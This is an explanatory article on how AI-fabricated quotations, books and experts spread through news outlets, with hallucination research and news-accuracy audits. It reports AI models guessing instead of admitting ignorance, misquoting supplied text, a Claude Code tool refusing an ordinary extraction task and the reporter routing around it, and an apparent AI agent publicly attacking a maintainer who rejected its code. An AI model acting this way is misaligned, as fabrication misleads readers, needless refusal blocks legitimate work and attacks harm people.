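# How fabricated AI facts spread through media into public knowledge

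## How an invented statement comes to look like a sourced fact

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, write fluent text on almost any subject. Some of the specific statements in that text are false, such as quotations nobody said or references to books and studies that do not exist. Researchers usually call these false statements hallucinations, but a plainer name is fabrications.

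A statement invented by an AI can mislead people beyond the original chat user when a writer copies it into an article. Other outlets repeat the article, an encyclopedia editor cites it, and later AI systems find the claim on the web with a respectable source attached. A reader who checks the claim will then find it in several places, and may have no way to see that all of them go back to one chatbot answer.

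### Why language models produce false specifics

A language model learns to estimate which words tend to follow which from a very large body of text, called its training data. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. "She was born on 15 June" can be a likely sentence even if the date is wrong, and no step in this process checks the date against a birth record.

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title that was plausible for a computer scientist's dissertation.

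Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns. Since birthdays follow no pattern, a model that has not absorbed a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one to choose from. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem about such errors. They consider a set of true statements mixed with an equal number of random false ones, and use the model's own probabilities to sort the two. The share of the model's generated statements that are false is at least about twice the share it sorts wrongly, less two corrections that are small in cases like birthdays. Where the data hold no pattern and no record of the fact, sorting is close to a coin toss, so nearly everything the model generates on that point will be wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training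 data contain no errors.

The theorem applies to a model that has completed only the first stage of training, and it would not apply to one that always answered "I don't know". Developers then refine their models and should use this stage to teach them to admit when they don't know, but much of the incentive is to guess. Most standard tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Human raters, whose preferences developers also use in training, often favour confident and fluent answers over hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

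Researchers disagree about how much of this problem better training could fix. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, but also evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. These findings are compatible, because the proof covers every possible input and doesn't determine how often models err on the questions people ask. The signals suggest that a model could often flag a guess if its developers rewarded it for doing so.

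### Training data and retrieval

Most assistants now also search the web while they answer. This lookup, called retrieval, gives the model pages to use for one answer but does not change the model. What a model learned from its training data stays until its developers retrain or replace it.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much chatbots' accuracy depends on web search. Over fourteen days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from that day's BBC reporting in six languages. With web search, the systems in their comparison scored 89 to 97%. Without it, they scored 51 to 61%, where chance would give 20%. The events were newer than the training data, so without search the systems had to rely on background knowledge and inference. Retrieval failures, such as landing on the wrong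 page, accounted for over 70% of all errors, and a model that found the right page almost always answered correctly.

That dependence also means that a bad page can produce a bad answer. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary at the top of its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), an essay on AI errors, opens with this episode. Correcting a web page can change what an assistant retrieves the same day, but it doesn't correct a falsehood that a model has already learned.

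### How often assistants misstate the news

In the first large test of AI assistants on news, BBC journalists reviewed 362 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity generated in December 2024. They found significant issues in 51% of them. Almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025).

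The BBC then repeated the exercise on a larger scale with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of Europe's public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 common questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written which. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, significant sourcing problems in 31% and significant inaccuracy in 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with at least one significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

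The 45% figure counts missing context and blurred opinion as well as false statements, so it is not a fabrication rate. The closest figure to one covers direct quotations, which had significant problems in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained them. Some were real words that had been altered or attributed to the wrong person, and others had no source that anyone could find. Asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity returned a section headed "Key Quotes" with a statement from a city council spokesperson that the BBC could not find in the cited article or anywhere else. The quotation next to it, from the union's general secretary, was a rewording of something she had really said, set in quotation marks and linked to a real BBC page.

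Several assistants also produced credible-looking web links that did not work, including some on the broadcasters' own sites. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited a broadcaster in the text ("according to CBC News") but linked to a different source or to none. The EBU acknowledges that the test may have encouraged this, because every question began with a request to use that broadcaster's material where possible.

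Those answers date from mid-2025, and the models that gave them have long since had successors. In newer tests, models do clearly better on well-posed questions. In the BBC-based test of February 2026, the best four systems all scored above 90%, though Suzgun and colleagues found that the best systems lost 11 to 13% when they had to answer in their own words. Every model scored lowest in Hindi, where the average was 79%. Scores fell much further when the researchers added a false detail to the question, as a user who half-remembers a story might. Models that had scored 88 to 96% dropped to between 19 and 70%, and the most vulnerable accepted the invented detail 64% of the time.

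In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda. The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The AI summaries in search engines did worse than both. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures still contained useful context. A separate audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), found that nearly one in nine claims in Google's summaries had no support in the cited pages. NPR reports that only a small fraction of these unsupported claims were invented; the rest lacked citations.

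These studies used different questions and definitions of failure, so their figures do not show a trend. Some of the newest tests are also poorly suited to catching fabrications. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tests AI news answers by the standards of senior journalists and intelligence analysts, but its source score does not yet penalize invented sources. Its fact-checkers mark a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicts it, and otherwise mark it true. That rule is sensible for disputed political claims, but an invented remark by a minor official could pass because there is unlikely to be a published denial.

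### Five steps from a chatbot to the public record

More people now meet such answers. Chatbot use for news reached 10% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) notes, and the previous year's figure was 7%. For a fabrication to become public knowledge, though, somebody has to carry it out of the chat. The route has five steps:

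1. **Generation.** A model produces a specific false statement.
2. **Uptake.** A person copies the statement into notes, a script, an article or an encyclopedia edit.
3. **Publication.** An outlet puts it before readers under its own name, and the chatbot drops out of sight.
4. **Reuse.** Other writers repeat the statement and cite the publication.
5. **Return to AI systems.** Assistants find the published claim by retrieval, or developers include it in the training data of a later model. (Repeated training on model output can also degrade models generally, an effect called model collapse.)

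Publication and reuse leave dated pages that anyone can compare, but uptake happens on a private screen, and outsiders usually learn of it only when the writer admits it or an error gives it away. A fabrication is also easiest to stop at uptake, because clicking on a dead link would often be enough to expose it. But Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they follow the links.

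When a chatbot falsely attributes a claim to a source, it may be repeating something that people made up. In the July 2026 test, Meta AI credited the French magazine *Le Point* with a report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The magazine had run no such story. Pro-Russian sites had spread the claim in a video that imitated the magazine's branding, as NPR explains, and Meta AI repeated it.

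### Circular reporting before chatbots

Unsourced claims were gaining citations long before language models existed. Circular reporting occurs when several sources seem to confirm a claim but all draw on the same origin. In a related process called citation laundering, a claim with no sound source gains credibility because it is published and others then cite the publication. This can be deliberate, but it can also happen when a few people each trust the one before them.

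In a well-known case from July 2008, an American student named Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". He did it as a private joke and gave no source. British newspapers picked up the name. Wikipedia editors could then cite a newspaper for it, so the article gained a reference that looked sound but traced back to the article itself. Wikipedians call this loop citogenesis, after a 2011 comic strip by Randall Munroe.

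Publication and reuse work as they did then. Language models mostly change how invented statements are first produced. Breves had to think up his joke and type it in, whereas a model can generate thousands of plausible specifics with almost no human effort. The supply of AI-written news is already large. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) lists NewsGuard's count of 2,089 news websites running undisclosed AI-generated material, and Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were at least partly AI-written, a fact seldom disclosed.

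Model output also reads like the work of someone who knows the subject. Shao suggests that its fluency and authoritative tone make fabrications persuasive, but grants that this still needs testing. The more important change may be that a chatbot can supply false support along with a false claim. The aardvark claim had no footnote in its article, so a careful reader could have noticed the gap. A chatbot can provide a statement, a named speaker and a link all at once, so an editor who checks only whether a source is given can miss the fabrication. In research papers, the same tendency produces citations to works that were never written.

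### Why three reports can be worth no more than one

Journalists and historians look for independent sources because agreement between them is hard to explain unless the claim is true. Odds can show the value of independence. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that a politician made a certain remark, and a newspaper is four times as likely to report the remark if she made it as if she did not. One report then moves the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

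If three newspapers each had their own reporter in the room, each report multiplies the odds by four:

1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64

Odds of 64 to 1 are a probability of about 98%. Suppose, however, that the second and third newspapers copied the first. Once the first story is out, the copies will appear whether or not the remark was real, so they leave the odds at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports believes the chance of error is about 1.5% when it is 20%.

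Papers that copy a story usually check it at least a little. If a quick check made each of the two later papers 1.5 times as likely to print a true remark as a false one, the odds that the remark was true would be 4 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%. Such a check adds some evidence, but far less than a reporter in the room would.

A fabrication can also lower the first factor. The calculation uses four because it assumes that a reporter heard something. If the first newspaper instead took the remark from a chatbot that would have produced an equally plausible quotation whether or not she ever spoke, its report also multiplies the odds by one. The odds are then still even after three newspapers have carried the story.

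## Invented quotations in news articles and a published book

Quotations are easier to check than most facts in a news story, because the words either appear in the original speech or blog post or they don't. Even so, several experienced writers published invented quotations in 2026, including some specialists in AI or its effects on journalism. Most had asked a chatbot to help them read, for example by summarizing a long report, rather than to write for them, and words from its answer were published as quotations.

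### The Ars Technica article

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer, rejected code submitted to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, believed that the account offering the code, MJ Rathbun, was an AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks online with little supervision. A post under the account's name then accused him of "gatekeeping", and Shambaugh described the episode on his blog on 12 February. It was unclear from the public evidence whether a program or a person had written the attack, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

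Ars Technica, a technology news site owned by Condé Nast, was preparing its own story. Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, had a draft from Thursday and wanted to add material from Shambaugh's post. He later explained what he did next in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*. He first tried to use an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to extract word-for-word passages and list them as references for his outline. The tool refused to process the post under its content rules because the post described harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why.

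At some point in that exchange, Edwards got a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which ended up in his outline as a quotation. He was working from bed with a fever. *Ars Technica's AI-Fabricated Quotes* (2026) reproduces his admission that he did not check the quotations in his outline against the blog before putting them in his draft.

Ars published the article on the afternoon of Friday 13 February, under the names of Edwards and a colleague, Kyle Orland. It quoted Shambaugh as predicting that the boundary between "human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". The quoted words do not appear in his blog post. Shambaugh added a note to his blog saying that he had never spoken to Ars and had not written them. 404 Media reports that Ars pulled the article later that day. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal two days later, which may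 be when an editor's note replaced the article.

In that note, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher apologised for "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and said a review of recent work had found no others. Edwards took full responsibility and said Orland had no part in the error. On 27 February, the site's creative director told readers that the review was complete and promised a public guide to how Ars uses AI. By the next day, Edwards's biography on the site was in the past tense. Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Ars had dismissed Edwards.

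The site also rewrote its rules. The old policy banned publishing AI-generated material unless Ars labelled it and presented it as a demonstration. Edwards believed he had followed it, because he and Orland had written the article themselves. The new policy applies earlier, at uptake. Reporters may not use AI tools to "generate, extract, or summarise material" that they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of AI mishaps kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, prints the new wording. The new policy would have ruled out Edwards's first tool even if the tool had worked perfectly.

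PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports a different explanation from Shambaugh, who guessed that a tool had failed to open his blog, which blocks AI systems from collecting its text, and had made something up. If Edwards is right that he pasted the text in, ChatGPT had the real words and still produced different ones. Edwards's account deserves more weight because he was the one using the tool, though he does not say whether he or ChatGPT added the quotation marks. The cause matters for prevention because a reporter can get around a blocked page by supplying the text, but if a model can misquote text it has been given, the reporter still has to compare its answer with the original.

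Using software to pick out quotations is common, though Pixel Envy wonders why anyone would need it for a fairly short blog post. *Ars Technica's AI-Fabricated Quotes* compares the practice with asking a model to collect figures from web pages into a table. A wrong figure in such a table may be harder to catch than an invented quotation, since a reader can search the source for a distinctive phrase.

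### Summaries that became quotations

Edwards made his mistake in one article, but Peter Vandermeersch made a similar one many times. He had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC for nine years and then run the Irish arm of its owner, the publisher Mediahuis. In October 2025 he became the group's fellow for journalism and society. The role included "exploring the responsible use of AI in newsrooms", according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026). He also wrote a newsletter about journalism.

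For the newsletter, Vandermeersch gave long reports to ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool, then worked from their summaries. Menno van den Bos, a journalist investigating for NRC, looked for the quotations in the articles and studies that Vandermeersch cited. He could not trace dozens of them, which appeared in 15 of 53 pieces. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never made the statements. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch in March 2026. He wrote that he had often warned colleagues about exactly this mistake, because language models "produce irresistible quotes you are tempted to use as an author".

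Vandermeersch also said that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) treats the distinction between an invented quotation and a paraphrase presented as a quotation as important. A writer who prints an invention has failed to verify it, while one who turns a report of someone's views into direct speech has also broken a basic rule about quotation marks.

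At least one of the newsletters does not fit the paraphrase explanation. It discussed Journalism 2050, a special issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), and quoted eight commentators, including Emily Bell. Bell writes in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that none of the eight appeared anywhere in the project, so there was nothing to paraphrase. She co-hosts a podcast also called Journalism 2050, but she had not made the remark there either. When she searched for anything she might have said about "immersive knowledge", Google's AI Overview pointed her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on another subject.

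The *New York Times* also published an invented quotation in April 2026, attributing it to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative opposition. The quotation, supposedly from a speech in March, had him calling members of parliament who had switched parties "turncoats" and telling them to resign that night and fight by-elections. Poilievre had not used the word. According to the editors' note, which Tobitt reproduces, an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter had not checked it.

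The article now quotes an April speech in which Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to remove members who switch parties. The invented quotation correctly reflected his disapproval of party-switching, but it had a different remedy and harsher language. Someone who knew his politics well could have believed it was real.

A journalist at the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* asked an AI tool to condense expert quotations from one of the paper's earlier articles but did not include the article, and the tool produced made-up results. In May 2026 the paper removed a seven-paragraph section, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist. The most useful response would have been that no article was attached, but the tool guessed, which the usual tests reward models for doing.

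A year earlier, another Danish paper, *Politiken*, had published a fact box with wrong information about an author's prizes and books. *Politiken* has a tool that builds such boxes from its own archive, but someone had used a general AI tool instead. Both papers had correct material on file, but the software that wrote the false passages was not using it, and nothing in the form of the output showed this.

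These newspapers disagree with Ars about how much AI use to allow. *Berlingske* bans AI for "direct article production" but permits it for research and summaries if a journalist works through the results. Its editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said the journalist had broken both rules. The case for Ars's stricter ban is that a reporter who never takes attributed words from a model cannot forget to check them. Pixel Envy objects that such bans will be hard to maintain as language models become part of ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, and would prefer better ways to confirm that reporting is accurate. A ban is simple to state, but it is harder for an editor to tell whether a reporter has followed it than to compare a quotation with its source, which the editor can do whatever software the reporter used.

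### A book about truth

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, came out on 12 May 2026. It had more than 400 citations and had gone through five editorial rounds with over 4,000 tracked changes. On 17 May, Ben Mullin, a media reporter at the *New York Times*, asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the American military's research agency. On 19 May, the *Times* reported that the book contained quotations made up by AI. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, counts 26 quotations that did not hold up under scrutiny.

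Rosenbaum says that he wrote the book himself and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. He disclosed this use in the acknowledgments. Some of the bad quotations seem to have arisen differently from those in the newspaper cases. Rosenbaum says that the AI "fixed" quotations during editing as if they were ordinary prose. The 26 may therefore include altered versions of real remarks as well as complete inventions. The book attributed one quotation to the technology journalist Kara Swisher that she had never said. Rosenbaum has since replaced it in a new edition and confirmed the new wording with her.

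Rosenbaum says editors caught the obvious errors, such as dead links and false document numbers, and missed some that read cleanly. He has an interest in making the errors look hard to catch, but his explanation is plausible. Editing for style and sense removes the clumsiest fabrications first and leaves the most convincing. An invented quotation can survive five rounds of such editing if nobody looks it up, and it can become more persuasive as editors remove nearby errors that might have put a reader on guard.

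The same essay contains another doubtful use of a chatbot. Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed its answer, crediting it to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". He rightly told readers where the words came from, but a chatbot's answer is not a statement by the company that makes it.

Bell mentions another new book from that spring, by the British commentator Matt Goodwin, that appeared to contain made-up facts and quotations. A few of the web addresses in its citations seemed to include ChatGPT's name. Such an address is rare public evidence of chatbot use. It can show that a writer found a page through a chatbot, but not that the chatbot wrote the passage citing it.

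### The invented pardons

An earlier case comes closer to showing how a falsehood spreads. In December 2024, after President Joe Biden pardoned his son Hunter, American commentators looked for precedents. Ana Navarro-Cárdenas, a commentator on CNN and the talk show *The View*, wrote on X that President Woodrow Wilson had pardoned a brother-in-law named Hunter deButts. When readers objected, she told them to "take it up with Chat GPT". Elizabeth Lopatto, a journalist at The Verge, found no trace of a Wilson brother-in-law by that name, according to The Decoder's *Media personalities stumble as ChatGPT invents presidential pardon history*. *Esquire* and other outlets also published false precedents, claiming that George H. W. Bush had pardoned his son Neil and that Jimmy Carter had pardoned his brother Billy.

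Only the Wilson claim has a known link to ChatGPT. The origin of the Bush and Carter claims remains unclear, so there is not enough evidence to conclude that one chatbot's inventions spread from outlet to outlet. However, Lopatto found that ChatGPT consistently gave false answers about presidential pardons, and that Google's Gemini and Perplexity sometimes did too.

Those results also suggest that several writers could have received similar errors by asking the same chatbot similar questions. That would still be circular reporting, even if the writers had never read each other's work.

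The Decoder introduced a small human error when it paraphrased Lopatto, first writing that, according to her, deButts had never existed. Lopatto had said she could not prove that Wilson never pardoned a man of that name, only that any such man was not Wilson's brother-in-law. The Decoder corrected its article.

### How the errors came to light

| Case | Who raised the problem | How long the error stood |
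|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | Shambaugh, the man misquoted | Hours, according to 404 Media |
| Vandermeersch's newsletter | Van den Bos, for NRC | Up to about five months |
| Poilievre quotation | Not named in the editors' note | More than two weeks |
| *Berlingske* | Not named by Tobitt | Not given |
| *The Future of Truth* | Mullin, of the *New York Times* | Five days before the first query; printed copies keep the old text |
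| Wilson pardon | Readers on X | Readers had objected by 3 December 2024 |

Wherever the record names the person who raised the problem, that person was outside the publication. The quickest correction came when the person misquoted was alive, read the article and had a blog. Similarly, in January 2025 the novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss noticed that an article in the Dutch edition of *Harper's Bazaar* had the plot of his book wrong. He asked ChatGPT about the book and got much the same description. A false quotation is unlikely to be corrected this way if the person quoted has died or probably won't see the article. Leaving a source unnamed hides an error less reliably, since an unnamed source prompted Mullin to ask Rosenbaum for a citation.

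Vandermeersch realised late in 2025 that two of his pieces contained AI-generated quotations, but he left them unchanged. He writes in his post about the affair, *I am admitting my mistake*, that an NRC staff member raised the unverifiable quotations with him before the paper published its findings. By then the earliest pieces could have been online for about five months.

The accounts of these cases mostly cover what the writer did and how the publication responded, with little about who else used the false words. The Irish Times argues that Vandermeersch had a clear duty to inform the editors of an Irish newspaper once he knew of the problems, which implies that his work had appeared there as well as in the newsletter. That would mean he published in two places, not that another journalist relied on his work. In the pardon case, several outlets published similar falsehoods, but no one has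 shown that they shared a source. No case here has been traced all the way from a chatbot, through one publication, to an independent writer who cites that publication.

### What a list of scandals leaves out

Tobitt's list shows how errors happen, but it cannot be used to calculate an error rate. It includes only errors that somebody noticed and made public, and it doesn't count the articles in which journalists used AI without error or in which nobody noticed the errors. Some errors are also more likely to become public than others. Well-known outlets have more readers to complain, and an AI error by a reporter who covers AI is more newsworthy than a misquotation in a local story.

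The entries also range from invented writers to cases with no known falsehood, such as an August 2026 column in the *Financial Times* by a Harvard professor who had used AI to shorten a draft, against the paper's rules. A longer list next year could mean that errors had become more common, or only that more people were looking for them. The list also omits misquotations by journalists who used no AI, so readers cannot use it to judge whether AI tools have made the problem worse.

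For a few cases, both the number of faulty articles and the total number are known. NRC's investigation found problems in 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 pieces, or 28%. In January 2023 the technology site CNET corrected 41 of 77 articles it had produced with an AI tool. Only a small number needed substantial changes, and others had faults such as incomplete company names. Both counts began after someone had found an error, so they probably overstate how often ordinary AI-assisted work contains errors.

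The audit of American newspapers mentioned earlier collected articles whether or not anyone had complained about them. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, gathered 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They ran each article through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and another 4.0% mixed, meaning that a person seemed to have written some passages and a model others. It flagged 9.3% of articles at newspapers with circulations below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven authors disclosed the use of AI.

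The count depends on the detector. To measure how often Pangram wrongly flags human writing, Russell and colleagues ran it on 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged five. At that rate, about 190 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be false alarms, far too few to explain the total. A second detector, GPTZero, found AI in only 392 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. The overall share is therefore more reliable than the label on any one article. Russell and colleagues warn against treating a label as proof of authorship.

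The main count measures AI use, and an AI-written article can be accurate. To measure error, the researchers checked by hand 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one false claim in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and in five of those labelled human-written. One AI-labelled article reported on a meeting of a board of commissioners, and most of its quotations did not appear in the transcript. Most of these were close to what people had said but used different words, the same fault Edwards described at Ars.

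The gap between 41 and five is too large to be due to chance, but AI may not have caused all of it. AI-labelled articles come more often from small papers, which may have fewer editors, and they cover a different mix of subjects. The check also showed which claims were false but not where they came from, so some errors may have been in the reporter's notes before any model was involved.

If the two samples were typical, the collection would contain about 4,000 AI-labelled articles with a false claim and about 8,500 human-labelled ones. Human-labelled articles had a lower error rate, but there were many more of them. The 8,500 figure is very rough, because with five errors in 100 articles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2 and 11%. Even so, articles without detectable AI text may have made up most of those with false claims in the summer of 2025.

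AI-written quotations are not always invented. Pangram labelled some articles human-written even though they contained a quotation that looked like AI text. Russell and colleagues think the source for one such article, in the *Calexico Chronicle*, probably gave the reporter the AI-written statement. If so, the quotation is accurate in that the source did issue those words. Conversely, 76% of AI-flagged articles with at least one quotation of more than 50 words contained a long quotation that appeared to be human-written.

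Copying between newspapers was common in the same collection. It contained 16,580 articles that were exact or close copies of others, and the Associated Press news agency was the most frequent source. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the exact copies AI-generated, compared with 14.3% of the close copies. Russell and colleagues did not trace individual false claims through these articles, but the copying shows how easily one text can appear in many newspapers.

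## A syndicated reading list, invented writers and invented experts

Newspapers print much that their own staff did not write. They buy syndicated comics, puzzles and whole supplements, which companies sell to many outlets at once, and usually print them with little or no editing. They also take articles from freelance writers they have never met and quote experts whom public relations (PR) firms recommend. Newspapers that do this often assume that somebody else has checked the facts, or at least confirmed that the writer or expert exists.

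### The summer reading list

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried a supplement called "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer", which recommended 15 books. The authors were real, but ten of the books did not exist, according to KPBS (2025), a public radio station in California. One of the ten was *The Rainmakers*, a novel set in a near-future American West where artificial rain is a luxury. The list credited it to Percival Everett, who had just won the Pulitzer Prize for fiction.

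Some of the invented books would have passed a search by title alone, because real novels have the same titles. *What to Do with Fake Book Recommendations?*, a list that Canton Public Library staff put together in response, includes *Hurricane Season* by Brit Bennett and *Migrations* by Maggie O'Farrell. Fernanda Melchor wrote the real *Hurricane Season*, and Charlotte McConaghy wrote the real *Migrations*.

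The list had no byline. By the following Tuesday, journalists had worked out that most of the books were fake, and the freelance writer Marco Buscaglia had admitted generating part of the list with AI. He told 404 Media, for its article *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List*, that he was "completely embarrassed". Buscaglia said he normally checked such material, but Bauder (2025), of the Associated Press, reports that he had not done so this time.

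Buscaglia had supplied the list to King Features, a syndication company owned by the publisher Hearst. King Features said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of it. The policy could work only if freelancers followed it or admitted breaking it. Looking up the 15 titles and authors would have taken a few minutes and exposed the fakes, however Buscaglia had produced them.

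The *Sun-Times* did not look them up either. It published the supplement "without review from our editorial team", according to a statement that Tobitt reproduces. The paper first said, in a response quoted by Literary Hub, that the section was not editorial content and that the newsroom had neither created nor approved it. Readers could not have known that, because the paper had not told them the section came from an outside company.

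*The Philadelphia Inquirer* ran the same supplement, and King Features said there were a "handful" of publishing partners in all. A reader who saw *The Rainmakers* recommended in both Chicago and Philadelphia would still have been relying on Buscaglia alone.

King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia. The *Sun-Times* removed the section from its electronic edition and now requires licensed editorial material to meet the paper's own standards and carry a label saying where it came from. The label helps readers judge the material, but catching an invented book requires vetting. The *Inquirer*'s editor, Gabriel Escobar, called the use of AI a serious breach of the paper's internal policies and said the paper was looking at better ways to vet supplements.

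*Sports Illustrated* had run into a similar problem in November 2023, when the technology site Futurism found that several of the magazine's product reviewers had fake names and AI-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher, Arena Group, had licensed the reviews from AdVon Commerce and had to ask AdVon who had written them. Arena Group blamed AdVon and passed on its assurance that humans had written every review, but two of Futurism's sources said that AI had written some of the content.

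### Margaux Blanchard

In spring 2025 someone using the name Margaux Blanchard offered the technology magazine *Wired* a story about couples who marry in online spaces such as the video game Minecraft. *Wired* accepted it, and the writer answered editors' notes promptly and pleasantly. The article appeared in May and quoted several people who do not seem to exist.

An editor at *Wired* grew suspicious when Blanchard could not supply the details that the magazine's payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. The editor ran the article through two AI-detection tools, and both classified it as likely human writing. After examining the story more closely and exchanging more messages with the writer, the editor concluded that the story was an AI fabrication. The head of the research desk made further checks, and *Wired* withdrew the article.

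Tobitt reports in *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'* that *Wired*'s managers later published an account of what had gone wrong. First-time contributors should generally get a proper fact-check and a second edit from a more senior editor, and this article had neither. *Wired* already had these procedures, which might have stopped the article, but did not apply them.

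Other outlets left Blanchard's work online until August. That month Jacob Furedi, who edits a newsletter called Dispatch, alerted Press Gazette to a pitch he had received about "Gravemont", supposedly an old mining town in Colorado where people now train in death investigation. The Mill's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* recounts that Furedi had been looking for stories like this, but grew suspicious when he tried to find out more about the town. Press Gazette then looked through Blanchard's published articles and found that most of them named people whose details it could not verify online.

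Business Insider removed two first-person essays by Blanchard. The San Francisco site SFGate took down an article about Disneyland influencers, and Naked Politics, a British site for young people, took down one about children's mental health services because it could not trace the experts quoted. Business Insider then searched its archive and removed 38 essays in all over concerns about who the authors were or whether their stories were true. One author, Nate Giovanni, described having two teenage daughters and a small son in a December 2024 essay, and two sons aged eight and nine in an essay three months later, according to press reports summarised by Slashdot.

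Editors who questioned Blanchard before buying anything had an easier time. One, at a magazine that publishes long reported stories, rejected the pitch as too general but described an imaginary interviewee to show what a good proposal would include. Blanchard replied with a reporting plan that included an interview with the imaginary person. A quick search showed that several other proposed interviewees did not exist either.

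### The trust cascade

Another editor, who commented as "Mike" under Press Gazette's first report, had asked Blanchard for samples of earlier work and received two scholarly papers. He searched for their titles and found that other people had written both. Blanchard had pasted a new name over theirs on the first page but left one of the original surnames at the top of later pages. Mike thought he had been lucky to hear from Blanchard early. He wrote that he "might have fallen for it" if he had seen bylines in well-known publications.

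Mike was describing a trust cascade, in which an editor accepts a writer, an expert or a claim because other outlets have already published it. Each acceptance makes the next one easier, even though each editor may have checked no more than the last.

In September 2026 Policy Options (2026), a Canadian magazine about public policy, removed an article by "Daniel Robson" because it could not resolve concerns about who the contributor was. Kestler-D'Amours (2026) reports in *Canadian websites take down articles written by suspected fake, AI-generated persona* that other Canadian sites also removed Robson's articles, saying that nobody could verify his identity and that it was probably AI-generated. Freelance writers usually offer published work as their credentials. Once one site had published Robson, an editor who looked him up would have found a real article on a Canadian site, and later editors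 would have found several. The removals do not establish how much each editor relied on those bylines.

The trouble with bylines as proof is that acceptances are public and refusals are private. Suppose an invented writer pitches ten editors, and each has an 80% chance of spotting the deception, independently of the others. The chance that all ten spot it is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

so the writer has an 89% chance of getting at least one article published, and will get two on average. The eleventh editor can find those two articles but has no way to see the eight refusals. A byline is still some evidence, since a real and capable writer would have got more than two acceptances out of ten. It is worth much less if the earlier editors were themselves going by bylines, for the same reason that a copied news report adds little to the original.

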